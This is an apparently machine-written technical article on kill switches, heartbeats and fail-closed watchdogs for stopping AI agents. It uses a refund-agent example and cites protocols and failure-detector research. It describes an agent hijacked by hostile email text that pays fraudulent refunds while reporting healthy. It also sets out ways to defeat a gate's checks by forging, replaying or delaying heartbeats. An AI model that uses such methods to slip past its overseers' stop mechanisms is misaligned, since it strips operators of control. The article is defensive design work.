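# Kill switches and fail-closed watchdogs for AI agents

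## What kill switches, watchdogs and heartbeats are

A kill switch stops a system when someone or something triggers it. A dead man's switch stops a system unless a signal keeps arriving. Both come from machinery. The red emergency button on a factory press is a kill switch, and the pedal that a train driver must hold down is a dead man's switch. Engineers now build both for AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model acts through software tools as well as answering questions. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports on a bill in the US Congress that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them.

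People use the term "kill switch" loosely. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026), a benchmark of ways to halt a misbehaving agent, counts dead man's controls as a type of kill switch. Anyone building a stop mechanism needs to distinguish the two, because a broken kill switch leaves the system running, while a dead man's switch stops it when the signal is lost.

### What stopping an agent means

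An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around the model feeds it instructions, reads its output and runs any tool requested in the output, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The operator is the person or team responsible for running and stopping the agent.

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent's software passes the message to the model, whose output requests the order record. The software fetches the record and gives it to the model, whose next output requests a $40 refund. The software then sends that request to the payment company, which is the first step that costs the shop money.

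Stopping this agent therefore has to mean that no further refund takes effect, whether or not the process ends. Suppose the shop puts a gate between the agent and the payment company, a component that allows or denies each action before it takes effect. A stopped agent can then keep reading complaints and producing refund requests, but the gate denies them and nobody gets paid. (A research process at OpenAI may likewise keep running after Control Room, the company's stop mechanism, cuts it off from further model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.) Ending the process may not be enough, because a second copy of the agent may be running on another machine, or a refund request may already be in a queue that other software will process. Stopping the agent also doesn't reverse refunds that the payment company has already accepted.

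A gate also works without the model's cooperation. Whether an operator can stop a model is a separate question from whether the model is disposed to accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility. Lee and colleagues describe the ability to halt a process as a property of the environment it runs in. But their experiments put halt messages into web pages that malicious agents read, so success depended on the model complying, which was a matter of chance and varied strongly from model to model. If only the gate holds the key to the payment account, the shop does not have to rely on the model complying.

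### Orders and silence

The more familiar way to stop something is for a person to order it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work.

An order stops the refund agent only if a person or a monitoring program notices the bad refunds and decides to act, the order reaches the gate, and the gate carries it out. Lee and colleagues separate two of the possible failures: delivery, where the signal never reaches the agent, and compliance, where the agent receives it and carries on. Both assume that someone sent a signal. Suppose instead that the shop's monitoring program crashes at 2:00 a.m., and at 2:20 a customer finds a wording that gets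 the agent to refund orders nobody placed. The gate receives no stop order, just as on a night when nothing is wrong, so it keeps allowing refunds until the staff arrive.

The remedy is to have the gate allow refunds only while it keeps receiving heartbeats, which are small messages that the monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. A crash, a cut cable, an expired certificate or an attack on the connection then stops the refunds, because it stops the heartbeats. The stop doesn't depend on a working channel, but it does require a gate with a reliable clock and heartbeats that an attacker cannot forge.

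A system that stops on silence still needs explicit stop orders. A monitor that is running normally but misses the fraud will keep sending heartbeats, so a person who spots the fraud first needs a button to press. The monitor can also order a stop by deliberately withholding its heartbeat, much as someone mowing a lawn stops the blade by letting go of the bar. This is slower than sending an explicit order over a working channel, because the gate has to wait before it can treat the silence as a stop signal. A careful design would probably do both at once.

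Both ideas predate AI agents. Tram and train companies adopted the dead man's control as electric traction made it possible to run with one person in the cab. If the driver lets go of the handle or pedal, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. Steam locomotives had also carried a fireman, who could usually stop the train. But a pedal can stay down even when the driver is unconscious. In 2003, a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and his slumped body kept the pedal pressed. The train derailed at speed and seven people died, including the driver. Many railways now add a vigilance device, which requires the driver to release the pedal and press it again at intervals (about every 30 seconds in a common European version). This repeated action is much closer to a heartbeat than steady pressure is.

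The other ancestor is the hardware watchdog timer, a circuit that counts down while a computer runs. Software that is working properly resets the count before it reaches zero. If the software hangs, the count runs out, and the circuit typically forces the equipment into a safe state and restarts the computer. Space probes rely on such timers because nobody can reach a probe to restart its computer by hand.

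### Two directions of heartbeat

The driver's pedal tests whether anyone is still in charge of the train, whereas the watchdog timer, though similar, tests whether the machine itself works. Heartbeats for AI agents can likewise test either the supervisor's presence or the agent's operation. A design that confuses the two can have many heartbeats and still leave the agent unsupervised.

A heartbeat from an agent shows that the agent works. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting what agents are doing, has each agent send heartbeats to a status server. In its worked example, an agent has declared an interval of ten seconds, and after 25 seconds without any message the server marks it "unreachable" and notifies whoever is watching. The protocol uses heartbeats instead of asking the agent for its status because a crashed agent cannot answer.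 *Muslim* (2026) describes an Arabic voice assistant whose agent ran on a computer that could go silent while the website in front of it answered every request normally. Checking the website would not reveal the failure, so the agent sent its heartbeat to a monitor outside both.

Such a judge is generally called a watchdog, a separate component that acts when an expected heartbeat does not arrive in time. In these two systems, the watchdog reports an outage. This is useful for the refund shop because customers are waiting, but it does little for safety, since a crashed agent issues no refunds. The dangerous agent is one that has been taken over by hostile text in a customer's email and is paying out refunds at full speed while its heartbeat stays regular. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can emit well-formed heartbeats indefinitely.

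A heartbeat from the monitor or the operator to the gate shows that oversight is working, and the loss of this heartbeat should trigger denial. The draft by Gosmar and colleagues suggests a similar response when a program that watches other agents falls silent, which is to reduce those agents' permissions until they are watched again. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), an agent's credentials stay valid only while the parent agent that started it keeps proving that it is alive.

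For the refund agent, the two heartbeats combine like this:

| What has happened | Agent's heartbeat | Monitor's heartbeat to the gate | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent crashes | Stops | Continues | The watchdog alerts the operator |
| The monitor crashes | Continues | Stops | The gate denies refunds |
| The link from monitor to gate breaks | Continues | Does not arrive | The gate denies refunds |
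| The agent pays false claims and the monitor notices | Continues | Continues | The monitor orders a stop |
| The agent pays false claims and the monitor notices nothing | Continues | Continues | Refunds go on until a person orders a stop |

The last row is the one that no heartbeat can mend.

Some agent products use "heartbeat" to mean something else. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a documentation page for an open-source agent framework, describes a timer that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to check whether anything needs attention. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* uses the word in the same way, for an instruction that the Hermes agent receives at set intervals. Switching off this kind of heartbeat cancels the scheduled wake-ups but doesn't stop the agent from acting when a user writes to it.

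### What the gate does when the signal is missing

Suppose the shop's monitor sends the gate a heartbeat every ten seconds, and the operator sets a timeout of 30 seconds. The timeout is how long the gate relies on the last heartbeat without receiving another. At 31 seconds, that heartbeat is stale. It may have been true when the monitor sent it, but it is no longer evidence that anyone is watching.

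When the signal is stale, the gate can fail closed, denying every refund, including the $40 for the broken kettle, or fail open, allowing refunds as though the monitor were still there. The same choice arises when any part of the checking mechanism breaks. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool calls. One of its layers uses a language model to judge whether the call is dangerous. If the engine that runs this model becomes unavailable, the gateway denies all tool calls across the system until the engine recovers. Failing closed protects against a missing check but not against a check that runs and gives a confident wrong answer, for which the design has separate defences.

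Default deny, which is easily confused with failing closed, means that a working gate refuses any action that no rule expressly permits. For example, the shop's gate might permit refunds of up to $100 to the card that paid for the order. It would then refuse a refund to a new bank account, or a call to a tool that a developer had connected without telling anyone, because no rule allows either. A system can fail closed without default deny. The model-based layer in *Governed MCP* allows a call unless the model classifies it as dangerous with a confidence above 0.90, and it refuses all calls only when the layer itself fails.

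A watchdog is fairly harmless to add to a gate that withholds every action until permission arrives. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of whether stop commands in agent frameworks actually stop anything, describes a gate that holds an action until a decision comes and a watchdog that rejects the action if a time limit passes first. If the watchdog crashes, the action stays held and may wait indefinitely. The watchdog can only reject actions, and the formal proof of the gate's safety already covered every possible pattern of approvals and rejections, so adding the watchdog cannot invalidate the proof.

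A lease builds the time limit into the permission. An agent's right to issue refunds might end at 2:05, for example, unless the operator's system renews it. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew he recommended a similar measure, giving agents credentials that expire after a set time so that they "don't operate in perpetuity".

Engineers often call all of this "fail-safe", but the term is best avoided in a specification because it doesn't specify which state is safe. When the power fails, a fire door should unlock so that people can get out, while a bank vault should stay locked. For the refund agent, denial is safer, since a customer can wait a day for $40 but the shop may never recover money paid to a thief. An agent that controls cooling in a cold store is more like the fire door, because denying all its actions could spoil the stock.

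A stop can clear itself once its cause has gone, or it can be latched, which means it stays in force until someone with authority clears it. If the monitor crashes and restarts by itself four minutes later, a stop that clears itself lets the gate resume refunds at the first new heartbeat, and people may never learn that there was a gap. The protocol by Gosmar and colleagues includes both kinds of state. An "unreachable" agent returns to normal as soon as it sends any message, but an operator's quarantine stays until a component of the same or higher authority lifts it, whatever the agent itself reports.

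Either kind of stop can come at the wrong time. A false stop happens when nothing is wrong. For example, if a network fault blocks the heartbeats for half a minute while the monitor and the agent are both working properly, the gate denies honest customers their refunds. A missed stop happens when the shop needs a stop and doesn't get one, as on the night when the monitor had crashed and the gate was waiting for an order to stop. A shorter timeout reduces the time during which stops can be missed after a monitor fails, but makes false stops more frequent.

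## Choosing what the heartbeat must prove

A heartbeat proves that the code that sends it has just run. Whether it proves anything else depends on where that code sits in the program. If the refund shop's monitor sends its heartbeat from a timer unconnected to the refund checks, the checks can stop while the heartbeat continues, and the gate will keep allowing refunds. So it is best to first identify the safeguard that must be working when money leaves the shop, and then find a signal that stops when that safeguard does.

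### Six candidate signals

| Signal | Sender | What its arrival proves | What it leaves unproved | What its loss should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent process alive | The agent's software | The process can run code and reach the network | That the agent is working, or behaving | Raise an alert |
| Agent making progress | The agent's main work loop | The agent has finished another step | That the step was useful or honest | Raise an alert |
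| Monitor running and reading current data | The monitor, after each completed check | The monitor has examined recent refunds | That it would recognise a fraud | Deny refunds |
| Log store accepting records | The log store, by confirming a write | A record of the refund exists | That anyone will read it | Deny refunds |
| Policy service reachable | The policy service | The gate can get the current rules | That the rules are right | Deny refunds once the gate's copy of the rules is too old |
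| Operator present | A person, by a deliberate action | Somebody is there | That the person is paying attention | Deny the actions that need a person |

The last column depends on whether losing the signal would leave the next refund less protected. A crashed agent makes no refunds, so an alert is enough.

The usual response to that alert is to start a replacement, but the silent agent may be running normally behind a broken network link. *HearthNet* (2026), a system in which several agents run a smart home, uses heartbeats to assign work and leases to authorize actions. Its root agent marks another agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats and can then reassign its unfinished tasks. If the missing agent returns and sends a command under an expired lease, the root agent rejects the command, and the other agent must fetch the current state and request a new authorization. The shop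 needs a similar rule to prevent two agents from each refunding the same kettle.

A heartbeat is a weaker check on the log store than a confirmed write, because the store can respond to a health check while its disk is too full to take another record. The gate can instead write the record of each refund first and pass the refund on only after the store confirms the write.

With the policy service, however, the gate can work from a copy of the rules, provided that the copy expires. Rules change rarely, and asking the service about every $40 refund would make the shop depend on its speed. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, the gate denies every action once a set period has passed since its last attestation (a confirmation from a central authority). The paper acknowledges that an attacker who cuts the connection to the authority can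 then halt every agent in the affected zone, and it recommends redundant routes.

An operator's presence is the hardest of the six to establish. A browser session left logged in is weak evidence that anyone is there, much like the pedal held down by the driver's body at Waterfall. A prompt that the operator must answer every ten minutes is better, though people learn to dismiss prompts without reading them. The shop probably shouldn't make $40 refunds depend on an operator's presence, since nobody works there at night. It could require a recent answer for refunds above $100, since it would want a person to review those claims anyway.

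### How a heartbeat can outlive the work

A program can run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that the operating system schedules separately. Suppose the refund agent's developer gives the heartbeat its own thread because that is the easiest way to keep it regular. The thread sends a message every ten seconds. Meanwhile, the main thread has requested a record from the order database and is waiting, with no time limit, for a reply that will never come. The operating system keeps running the heartbeat thread, so the agent can look healthy for days without handling a complaint.

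The Agent Status Protocol, a draft standard that Gosmar and colleagues published in October 2026, has two measures against this. It is at version 0.1 and no standards body has endorsed it, but its rules are specific enough to borrow. The first measure is a recommendation to send the heartbeat from the main work loop, so that the heartbeat stops if the loop hangs. A loop that waits four minutes for a slow model will also miss heartbeats, so the developer has to make the loop able to send them while it waits.

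The other measure is a progress counter in the heartbeat. The agent increases the counter whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. An agent that opts in declares how long the counter may go without increasing. If the agent has a task marked "working" or "retrying" and the counter hasn't increased for that long, the status server marks the agent's health as "stalled" and notifies whoever is watching. The next heartbeat with a higher count clears the mark.

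An agent doesn't count as stalled if its only open tasks are waiting by design, such as those that need a user's input, await a person's approval, have been delegated or are in a queue. For example, a refund agent whose only open task is a $400 claim awaiting a manager's approval can sit idle all night. If it also has a "working" task and the counter doesn't advance, it counts as stalled. The draft recommends a separate limit for each agent and, where useful, each type of task, since generating an image or a 3D model can take far longer than writing a reply.

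The counter counts steps, not results. If an agent looks up the same missing order 500 times, it has completed 500 tool calls, and its counter rises throughout. As a cruder check, the draft lets an agent declare a maximum duration when it starts a task. The server may mark the task as timed out if it is still open after that, even if the agent has been active the whole time.

Only the server may assign "unreachable" and "stalled", because an agent whose main loop has hung can't judge its own state. The server bases these statuses on receiving no message for 2.5 declared intervals or seeing no rise in the counter. Messages about an agent from other components don't count as its heartbeat, because otherwise repeated complaints about a dead agent would keep it listed as alive. The server may also send one request to a health address the agent has supplied. A reply doesn't restore the agent's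 status, but it indicates to the operator that the fault is probably in the reporting path.

The draft keeps several kinds of status apart, so an agent can be online, healthy and quarantined at once, and whose word counts depends on the kind:

- **Whether the agent is running.** The server's "unreachable" and a supervisor program's "crashed" override the agent's own report until the agent sends something new.
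- **How well it is working.** Another agent's complaint, such as repeated timeouts when calling it, appears beside the agent's own report without replacing it. The draft leaves open whether several complaints that agree should be able to change the status.
- **Whether it is under restriction.** A report from an operator or a guardrail (a component that screens what agents produce) overrides the agent's own, and a guardrail can't lift an operator's restriction.

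All of this governs only what the server shows. A quarantine on the status page doesn't block a refund unless the gate reads the status and acts on it. The draft also lets the operator of a quarantined agent revoke the credential the agent uses to report to the server. The agent then appears as "unreachable" on every dashboard, but it can keep paying people if it still has its key to the payment account. Anyone who builds on the protocol has to revoke that key as well.

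The progress counter is no better than a plain heartbeat at revealing a compromised agent, and no liveness mechanism alone can do so. The agent produces its own count, and an attacker doesn't even need to forge it, because each fraudulent refund counts as a completed step. Progress is a good test only for a hung agent, so a loss of progress should trigger an alert.

### Signals that come too early, and questions with known answers

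A stall matters much more in the monitor, because the monitor's heartbeat keeps the gate open. Automotive and industrial engineers have long had this problem with software that watchdog timers supervise, and they have stronger signals than a regular pulse.

In AUTOSAR's *CP SWS WatchdogManager*, a specification for car software, developers place checkpoints in the code, and each one reports when the program reaches it. The watchdog manager can check how often a repeating task runs, how long the program takes between two checkpoints, and whether it reaches checkpoints in a permitted order. A single checkpoint at the start of a loop shows only that the loop started again. More checkpoints catch skipped steps but make the configuration larger. The shop's monitor could have one checkpoint after fetching new refund records, another after comparing them with the rules, and a third after saving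 its findings. It would send a heartbeat only after passing all three in order.

The specification also covers a watchdog manager that hangs. The manager regularly sets a counter, and a separate driver lowers the counter each time it resets the hardware timer. If the manager stops, the counter reaches zero, the driver stops resetting the timer and the hardware restarts the computer. As AUTOSAR points out, this doesn't help if the manager runs but evaluates the checkpoints wrongly, so the manager may need its own checkpoints.

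#### The windowed watchdog

A basic watchdog accepts any pulse that arrives before the deadline. Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part* gives the example of a processor stuck in a loop that sends pulses continuously at clock speed. A basic watchdog does not detect this fault because no pulse is late. A windowed watchdog also sets an earliest permitted time and treats any pulse before it as an error. In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* describes versions that count errors and reset the system only when enough have built up.

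Software monitors can fail in much the same way. Suppose the shop's monitor normally takes about ten seconds to fetch and check a batch of refunds. Then its database password expires, the query immediately returns an empty list, and the monitor sends a hundred heartbeats a second without checking any refunds. If the gate does not renew its permission when a heartbeat arrives less than five seconds after the previous one, it will close when the 30-second timeout runs out.

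The gate has to measure the gap from the previous arrival, whether or not it accepted that one. If it measures from the last accepted heartbeat, it will accept one from the stream every five seconds and stay open. It also has to tolerate some early arrivals, because a network can delay one heartbeat until just before the next. Under the rule above, the second of the pair doesn't renew the permission, but the following one does.

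#### The question-and-answer watchdog

A question-and-answer watchdog requires a computed reply, because good timing doesn't show that the program did the right thing. For the chips described in Texas Instruments' *TCAN1465-Q1, TCAN1469-Q1* (2024), the processor reads a question, calculates four bytes from it and writes them back in order, three in the first half of the cycle and the last in the second half. A correct reply lowers an error counter and brings a new question. Any mistake raises the counter and leaves the question unchanged. When the counter exceeds a threshold, the chip takes the action the designer chose, such as resetting the processor.

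A question-and-answer watchdog tests whether the processor works, but its questions aren't secret. Texas Instruments' *LP8764-Q1* (2022) allows the processor to generate the question itself by copying the watchdog's published circuit, though the watchdog still checks the answer against its own question. An impostor could do the same calculation, so this kind of watchdog detects malfunctions, but protection against forgery requires a separate mechanism.

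The closest equivalent for the refund monitor would be a test case. The gate writes an invented refund into the log that the monitor reads, sometimes an ordinary one and sometimes one that breaks the rules, and the monitor must return the right verdict. The invented refund never goes to the payment company. A right verdict shows that the monitor can read the log and that at least some of its rules work, but not that it would catch types of fraud the tests leave out. Test cases also show whether the feed to the monitor is working when there are few real refunds. At 3:00 a.m. the newest one may be four hours old, and its age alone can't show whether the feed has broken or customers are asleep.

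### Making the heartbeat fresh and authentic

If a heartbeat holds a gate open, an attacker has a reason to forge it. Internet routers have faced this problem for years with Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD), a protocol in which neighbouring routers exchange heartbeats, often many times a second, to detect a broken link. DeKok, Jethanandani and colleagues explain in *Meticulous Keyed ISAAC for Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD) Optimized Authentication* that an attacker can make a router treat a dead link as working by forging unauthenticated packets or replaying them, which means recording genuine packets and sending them again later.

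No single check catches every kind of message error. The OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of a standard for industrial communication, matches each kind of error to the checks that catch it. Only an integrity check catches corruption, and only a timeout catches excessive delay. Either a sequence number or a timeout catches an unintended repetition. The shop's heartbeat needs a signature, a sequence number and a one-time challenge, and the gate needs a reliable way to measure the heartbeat's age.

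The monitor signs each heartbeat with a private key, and the gate checks the signature with the matching public key. This proves which key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The private key has to be stored where the agent can't read it, because an agent that has the key can sign heartbeats after the monitor has stopped.

A signature alone doesn't prevent replay. Suppose the monitor sends a numbered heartbeat every ten seconds, and an attacker records number 4,812 at 1:40 a.m. The monitor crashes at 2:00, just after sending number 4,932. Fifteen seconds later, the attacker resends number 4,812. Its signature is valid because the monitor signed the original message, but the gate discards it because it accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. No new heartbeat arrives, and after the 30-second timeout the gate denies refunds.

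The number has to rise with every message. Some of BFD's older modes raise it only occasionally, and Bhatia, Zhang and Jethanandani (2015), in *Analysis of Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD) Security*, point out that an attacker can keep replaying the latest packet until the number changes. They also describe counters wrapping around. A 32-bit counter that rises every 3.3 milliseconds does so in less than 24 weeks, after which old packets can become acceptable. At one heartbeat every ten seconds, the same counter would last more than 1,300 years, so the danger for an agent's gate is a restart. If the gate kept the last number only in memory and restarts at 2:00:20, it accepts number 4,812 as new and opens even though the monitor is dead. Saving the number to disk prevents this, as does a random session identifier that the gate chooses at each start and the monitor has to include in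 what it signs. In the newer BFD design by DeKok and colleagues, the sender similarly chooses a new random seed for each session.

#### Heartbeats that an attacker holds back

An attacker can defeat both the signature and the sequence number by delaying heartbeats, without replaying any. Suppose the attacker controls the network between monitor and gate, and from 1:50 delivers the monitor's heartbeats in order but only one every 20 seconds. The gate stays open because 20 seconds is within the timeout. When the monitor crashes at 2:00, it has sent 60 heartbeats since 1:50 and the attacker has delivered 30. The other 30 are correctly signed and have higher sequence numbers than any the gate has accepted. By delivering them at the same pace, the attacker can keep the gate open for ten more minutes after the monitor has crashed.

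The fault is that the gate counts a heartbeat's age from its arrival. A timestamp from the monitor would expose the delay, but only if the two machines' clocks agree and the attacker can't tamper with either. With a one-time challenge, often called a nonce, the clocks don't have to agree. The gate sends the monitor an unpredictable number every ten seconds, the monitor includes the latest one in its signed heartbeat, and the gate counts the heartbeat's age from when it sent that number. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which sets out how one computer can check the state of another, describes this way of measuring freshness, which uses only the checking computer's clock.

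For the shop, a challenge sent at 1:57:25 can then keep the gate open only until 1:57:55, no matter when the reply arrives. Under the slow-delivery attack, the gate closes within about a minute of the attack starting, because the delay soon exceeds 30 seconds. The challenge would also have stopped the replay of number 4,812, even after a restart that wiped the counter. The sequence number is still worth keeping because it adds little overhead, shows how many heartbeats are missing, and catches repeats within the 30 seconds.

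A fresh challenge dates the reply but not the data behind it. A monitor can answer promptly while reading a copy of the refund records from yesterday. The IETF document's remedy is to add two differences:

age of the data = (time now − time the challenge was sent) + (time the reply was written − time the data were produced)

The gate measures how long ago it sent the challenge, and the monitor reports how old its newest data were when it replied. Each uses only its own clock, so the two clocks never have to agree. If the challenge went out 5 seconds ago and the monitor reports that its data were 40 seconds old, the data are now at most 45 seconds old, which is too old under a 30-second limit. This check relies on the monitor's figure being correct. The gate can avoid relying on it by putting the challenge inside the invented refund that it writes to the log. The monitor can then get the challenge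 only by reading the log, so the gate can use its own clock to time the whole route from the log through the monitor and back.

#### The clock that measures age

The gate should measure a heartbeat's age on a monotonic clock, which only counts upwards. The ordinary time of day is unsuitable because software corrects it, sometimes backwards. If a correction sets the gate's clock back an hour just after a heartbeat arrives, the gate treats that heartbeat as fresh for an hour and 30 seconds. On Linux, however, the standard monotonic clock doesn't count time while the machine is suspended, so after an hour's suspension the gate could still treat its last heartbeat as a few seconds old. The gate should use the Linux clock that includes suspended time, or deny everything on waking until a new heartbeat arrives.

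Hardware designers go further and put the watchdog outside the processor it guards, with a reliable power supply and, as In Compliance Magazine recommends, its own clock source. A watchdog that uses the processor's clock stops counting when that clock fails, so it misses the fault.

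## Setting the heartbeat interval and the timeout

With authentic heartbeats and a sound clock, a gate can measure the age of its last heartbeat, but it can't determine why the next one is late. If the refund shop's gate has received nothing for 12 seconds, the monitor may have crashed, or it may be waiting for a slow database query and about to send a heartbeat.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg considered networks with no limit on how long a message can take or how slowly a computer can run. On such a network, nobody can reliably tell a crashed program from one that is only "very slow", so no timeout is certain to be right. They therefore allowed failure detectors to make mistakes, and classified them by completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every program that has crashed. Accuracy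 limits the mistakes it makes about programs that are still running. A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every program, or accuracy alone by suspecting none.

In the algorithms Chandra and Toueg studied, a bad failure detector can keep a group of computers from reaching a decision but can't lead them to conflicting ones. A gate is less protected from detection errors. If it wrongly suspects that the monitor has failed, honest customers wait, but if it is slow to detect a real failure, the shop pays refunds that nobody is checking.

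That rules out a textbook technique outlined by Chandra and Toueg, in which a detector lengthens its timeout whenever a late heartbeat shows that a suspicion was wrong. In a gate, every period of network delay would cause a lasting increase in the time the agent can run unsupervised, and an attacker able to delay heartbeats could extend that time on purpose. Their paper also mentions Isis, an early toolkit that forced a wrongly suspected program to crash, which made the suspicion true. A gate that fails closed is more like Isis. It doesn't have to find out whether the monitor is dead, because it denies refunds either way.

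### Measuring speed and mistakes

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed measures that a builder can quantify. Detection time is the time from a crash until the detector begins to suspect the program permanently. For the shop, this is how long refunds continue after the monitor dies. The mistake rate is how often the detector suspects a program that is still running, which causes a false stop. The mistake duration is how long the detector takes to correct itself.

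The share of time a detector is right doesn't show how often it makes mistakes. Suppose one detector repeatedly alternates between being right for 12 seconds and wrong for 4, while another alternates between 3 seconds right and 1 second wrong. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. If the shop's stop clears itself, the total time spent closed probably matters most. The rate of mistakes matters more if the stop is latched, because a person has to clear it after each one.

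The usual timer restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives, and Chen and colleagues point out two faults in this design. A heartbeat that travels fast starts the timer early, which makes a false alarm about the next one more likely. A delayed heartbeat starts the timer late, and can even reopen a gate that has already closed. An attacker can exploit this second fault to hold the shop's gate open by delaying heartbeats.

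Their remedy is to start a heartbeat's validity period when the monitor sends it. The version they analyse needs synchronized clocks, but a gate gets much the same protection without synchronized clocks if it counts from when it issued its own one-time challenge.

They also show how to calculate the heartbeat interval from a set of requirements. In their example, the detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of heartbeats and delivers the rest in 0.02 seconds on average. The procedure gives an interval of 9.97 seconds.

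At an interval of 9.97 seconds, three more heartbeats leave the sender in the 30 seconds after each one. The third leaves with 90 milliseconds to spare, which is usually enough time for it to arrive. At an interval of exactly 10 seconds, the third always arrives just too late, so two losses in a row are enough to cause a mistake. By the same formula, this happens about every 28 hours. The shop's settings have this flaw, with a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a timeout of 30. A timeout of 25 or 35 seconds would be a better choice.

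### Two hundred gates

The Agent Status Protocol sets its limit at 2.5 intervals, avoiding a whole multiple. Gosmar and colleagues chose this figure to tolerate one lost heartbeat plus some variation in network delay, and they don't let a server set it below 2. Their rule is for agents reporting to a status server, but a gate can apply it to a monitor's heartbeat. The choice of interval still matters, because the draft accepts 1 to 300 seconds, and at 300 a monitor can be silent for twelve and a half minutes before the timeout triggers.

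Suppose one monitor sends a heartbeat every ten seconds to 200 gates, each of which controls one agent and has a 25-second timeout. The gates stay open for another 25 seconds if the monitor dies just after sending a heartbeat, and for 15 seconds if it dies just before the next one is due. If each agent acts every two seconds, the fleet takes 100 actions a second, so between 1,500 and 2,500 actions go through after the monitor dies. If each heartbeat reports a completed check, at least 2,500 actions go unchecked no matter when the monitor dies, because no check has been completed since the last heartbeat.

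Now suppose the monitor is healthy but the network loses 0.1% of heartbeats, each independently of the others. One loss leaves a gap of 20 seconds, which the timeout covers. Two in a row leave a gap of 30 seconds, and the gate closes. With *p* as the chance of losing a heartbeat and *k* as the number of losses in a row that outlast the timeout, the fleet's false stops are roughly:

false stops per day = gates × (86,400 ÷ interval in seconds) × *p*ᵏ

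For this fleet, 200 × 8,640 × 0.001² comes to about 1.7 a day. A timeout of 35 seconds requires three losses in a row, so the result falls a thousandfold, to one false stop in about 580 days. The price is ten more seconds of exposure, or 1,000 more actions. Sending heartbeats twice as often seems to be better still:

| Interval | Timeout | Losses in a row that close a gate | False stops across the fleet | Actions after the monitor dies |
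|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 25 s | 2 | 1.7 a day | 1,500 to 2,500 |
| 10 s | 35 s | 3 | One in about 580 days | 2,500 to 3,500 |
| 5 s | 22.5 s | 4 | One in about 790 years | 1,750 to 2,250 |

The 790-year figure is not credible. The formula multiplies the chances of separate losses, which is valid only if the losses are independent.

### When losses come together

Networks tend to lose messages in bursts. Suppose the overall loss rate stays at 0.1%, but a heartbeat that follows a lost one has a 50% chance of being lost too. With the 25-second timeout, the fleet has about 430 false stops a day instead of 1.7. Lengthening the timeout to 35 seconds only halves that number.

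For a week, Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan over the ordinary internet (*The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, 2004). The link lost about 23,000 of the 5.8 million heartbeats, or 0.4%. The losses came in 814 bursts, whereas independent losses would nearly all have been single ones. The longest burst was 1,093 heartbeats and lasted almost two minutes, and the five longest each lasted more than 50 seconds.

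A gate on that link with ten-second heartbeats and a 35-second timeout would have closed wrongly at least five times that week. If losses were independent, the same loss rate would cause one false stop in about five years. A link inside a modern data centre should lose far fewer messages than an intercontinental one did in 2004, but a restarting switch still interrupts every message passing through it.

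Chen and colleagues treat heartbeats as independent, but they note in a footnote that in practice this holds only if the sender spaces them far enough apart, by an amount that depends on the system. The five-second interval in the table therefore helps much less than it seems to. During a 40-second outage, the monitor misses eight heartbeats instead of four, and the gates still close.

Gates also tend to lose heartbeats at the same time, because all 200 listen to the same monitor. A 40-second fault in the monitor's network connection closes all of them at once, and so does a long pause in the monitor itself, even on a perfect network. False stops may average 1.7 a day, but realistically they will come as a quiet month followed by a minute in which the whole fleet stops, rather than as single agents occasionally idle for a few seconds.

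Recording actual silences is therefore better than multiplying probabilities. Sequence numbers show which heartbeats are missing, and a few weeks of records should include software updates, backups and certificate renewals, when long silences are likely. If the longest ordinary silence is 20 seconds, a 35-second timeout is reasonable. If it is 50 seconds and the operator can't accept that much exposure, no timeout will work, and the operator has to remove the cause of the long silences, for example by giving the monitor a second network path.

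### Timeouts that adapt

A detector can also learn from the gaps it observes. The phi accrual detector, which Hayashibara and colleagues built, doesn't give a verdict of "alive" or "dead". Its output is a level of suspicion, φ, that rises as the silence goes on:

φ = −log₁₀ P(the next heartbeat comes even later than this)

The detector keeps the arrival times of recent heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of the tests, and calculates the mean and variance of the gaps between them. It assumes the gaps follow a normal distribution and calculates the probability of a gap longer than the current silence. φ is 1 if that probability is 10%, 2 if it is 1%, and 3 if it is 0.1%. A program that acts at φ = 3 should, in theory, be wrong about once in a thousand times.

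For example, if the monitor's heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of half a second, φ reaches 3 about 11.5 seconds after the last heartbeat. If the network deteriorates and the standard deviation grows to 5 seconds, φ takes about 25.5 seconds to reach 3.

The main advantage is that different actions can have different thresholds. In Hayashibara and colleagues' example, a master program hands out jobs to workers. The master stops sending new jobs to a silent worker at a low φ, gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others at a moderate φ, and removes the worker from its list at a high φ. Apache Pekko's documentation page *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes the same calculation in a toolkit for distributed programs, with a heartbeat every second by default.

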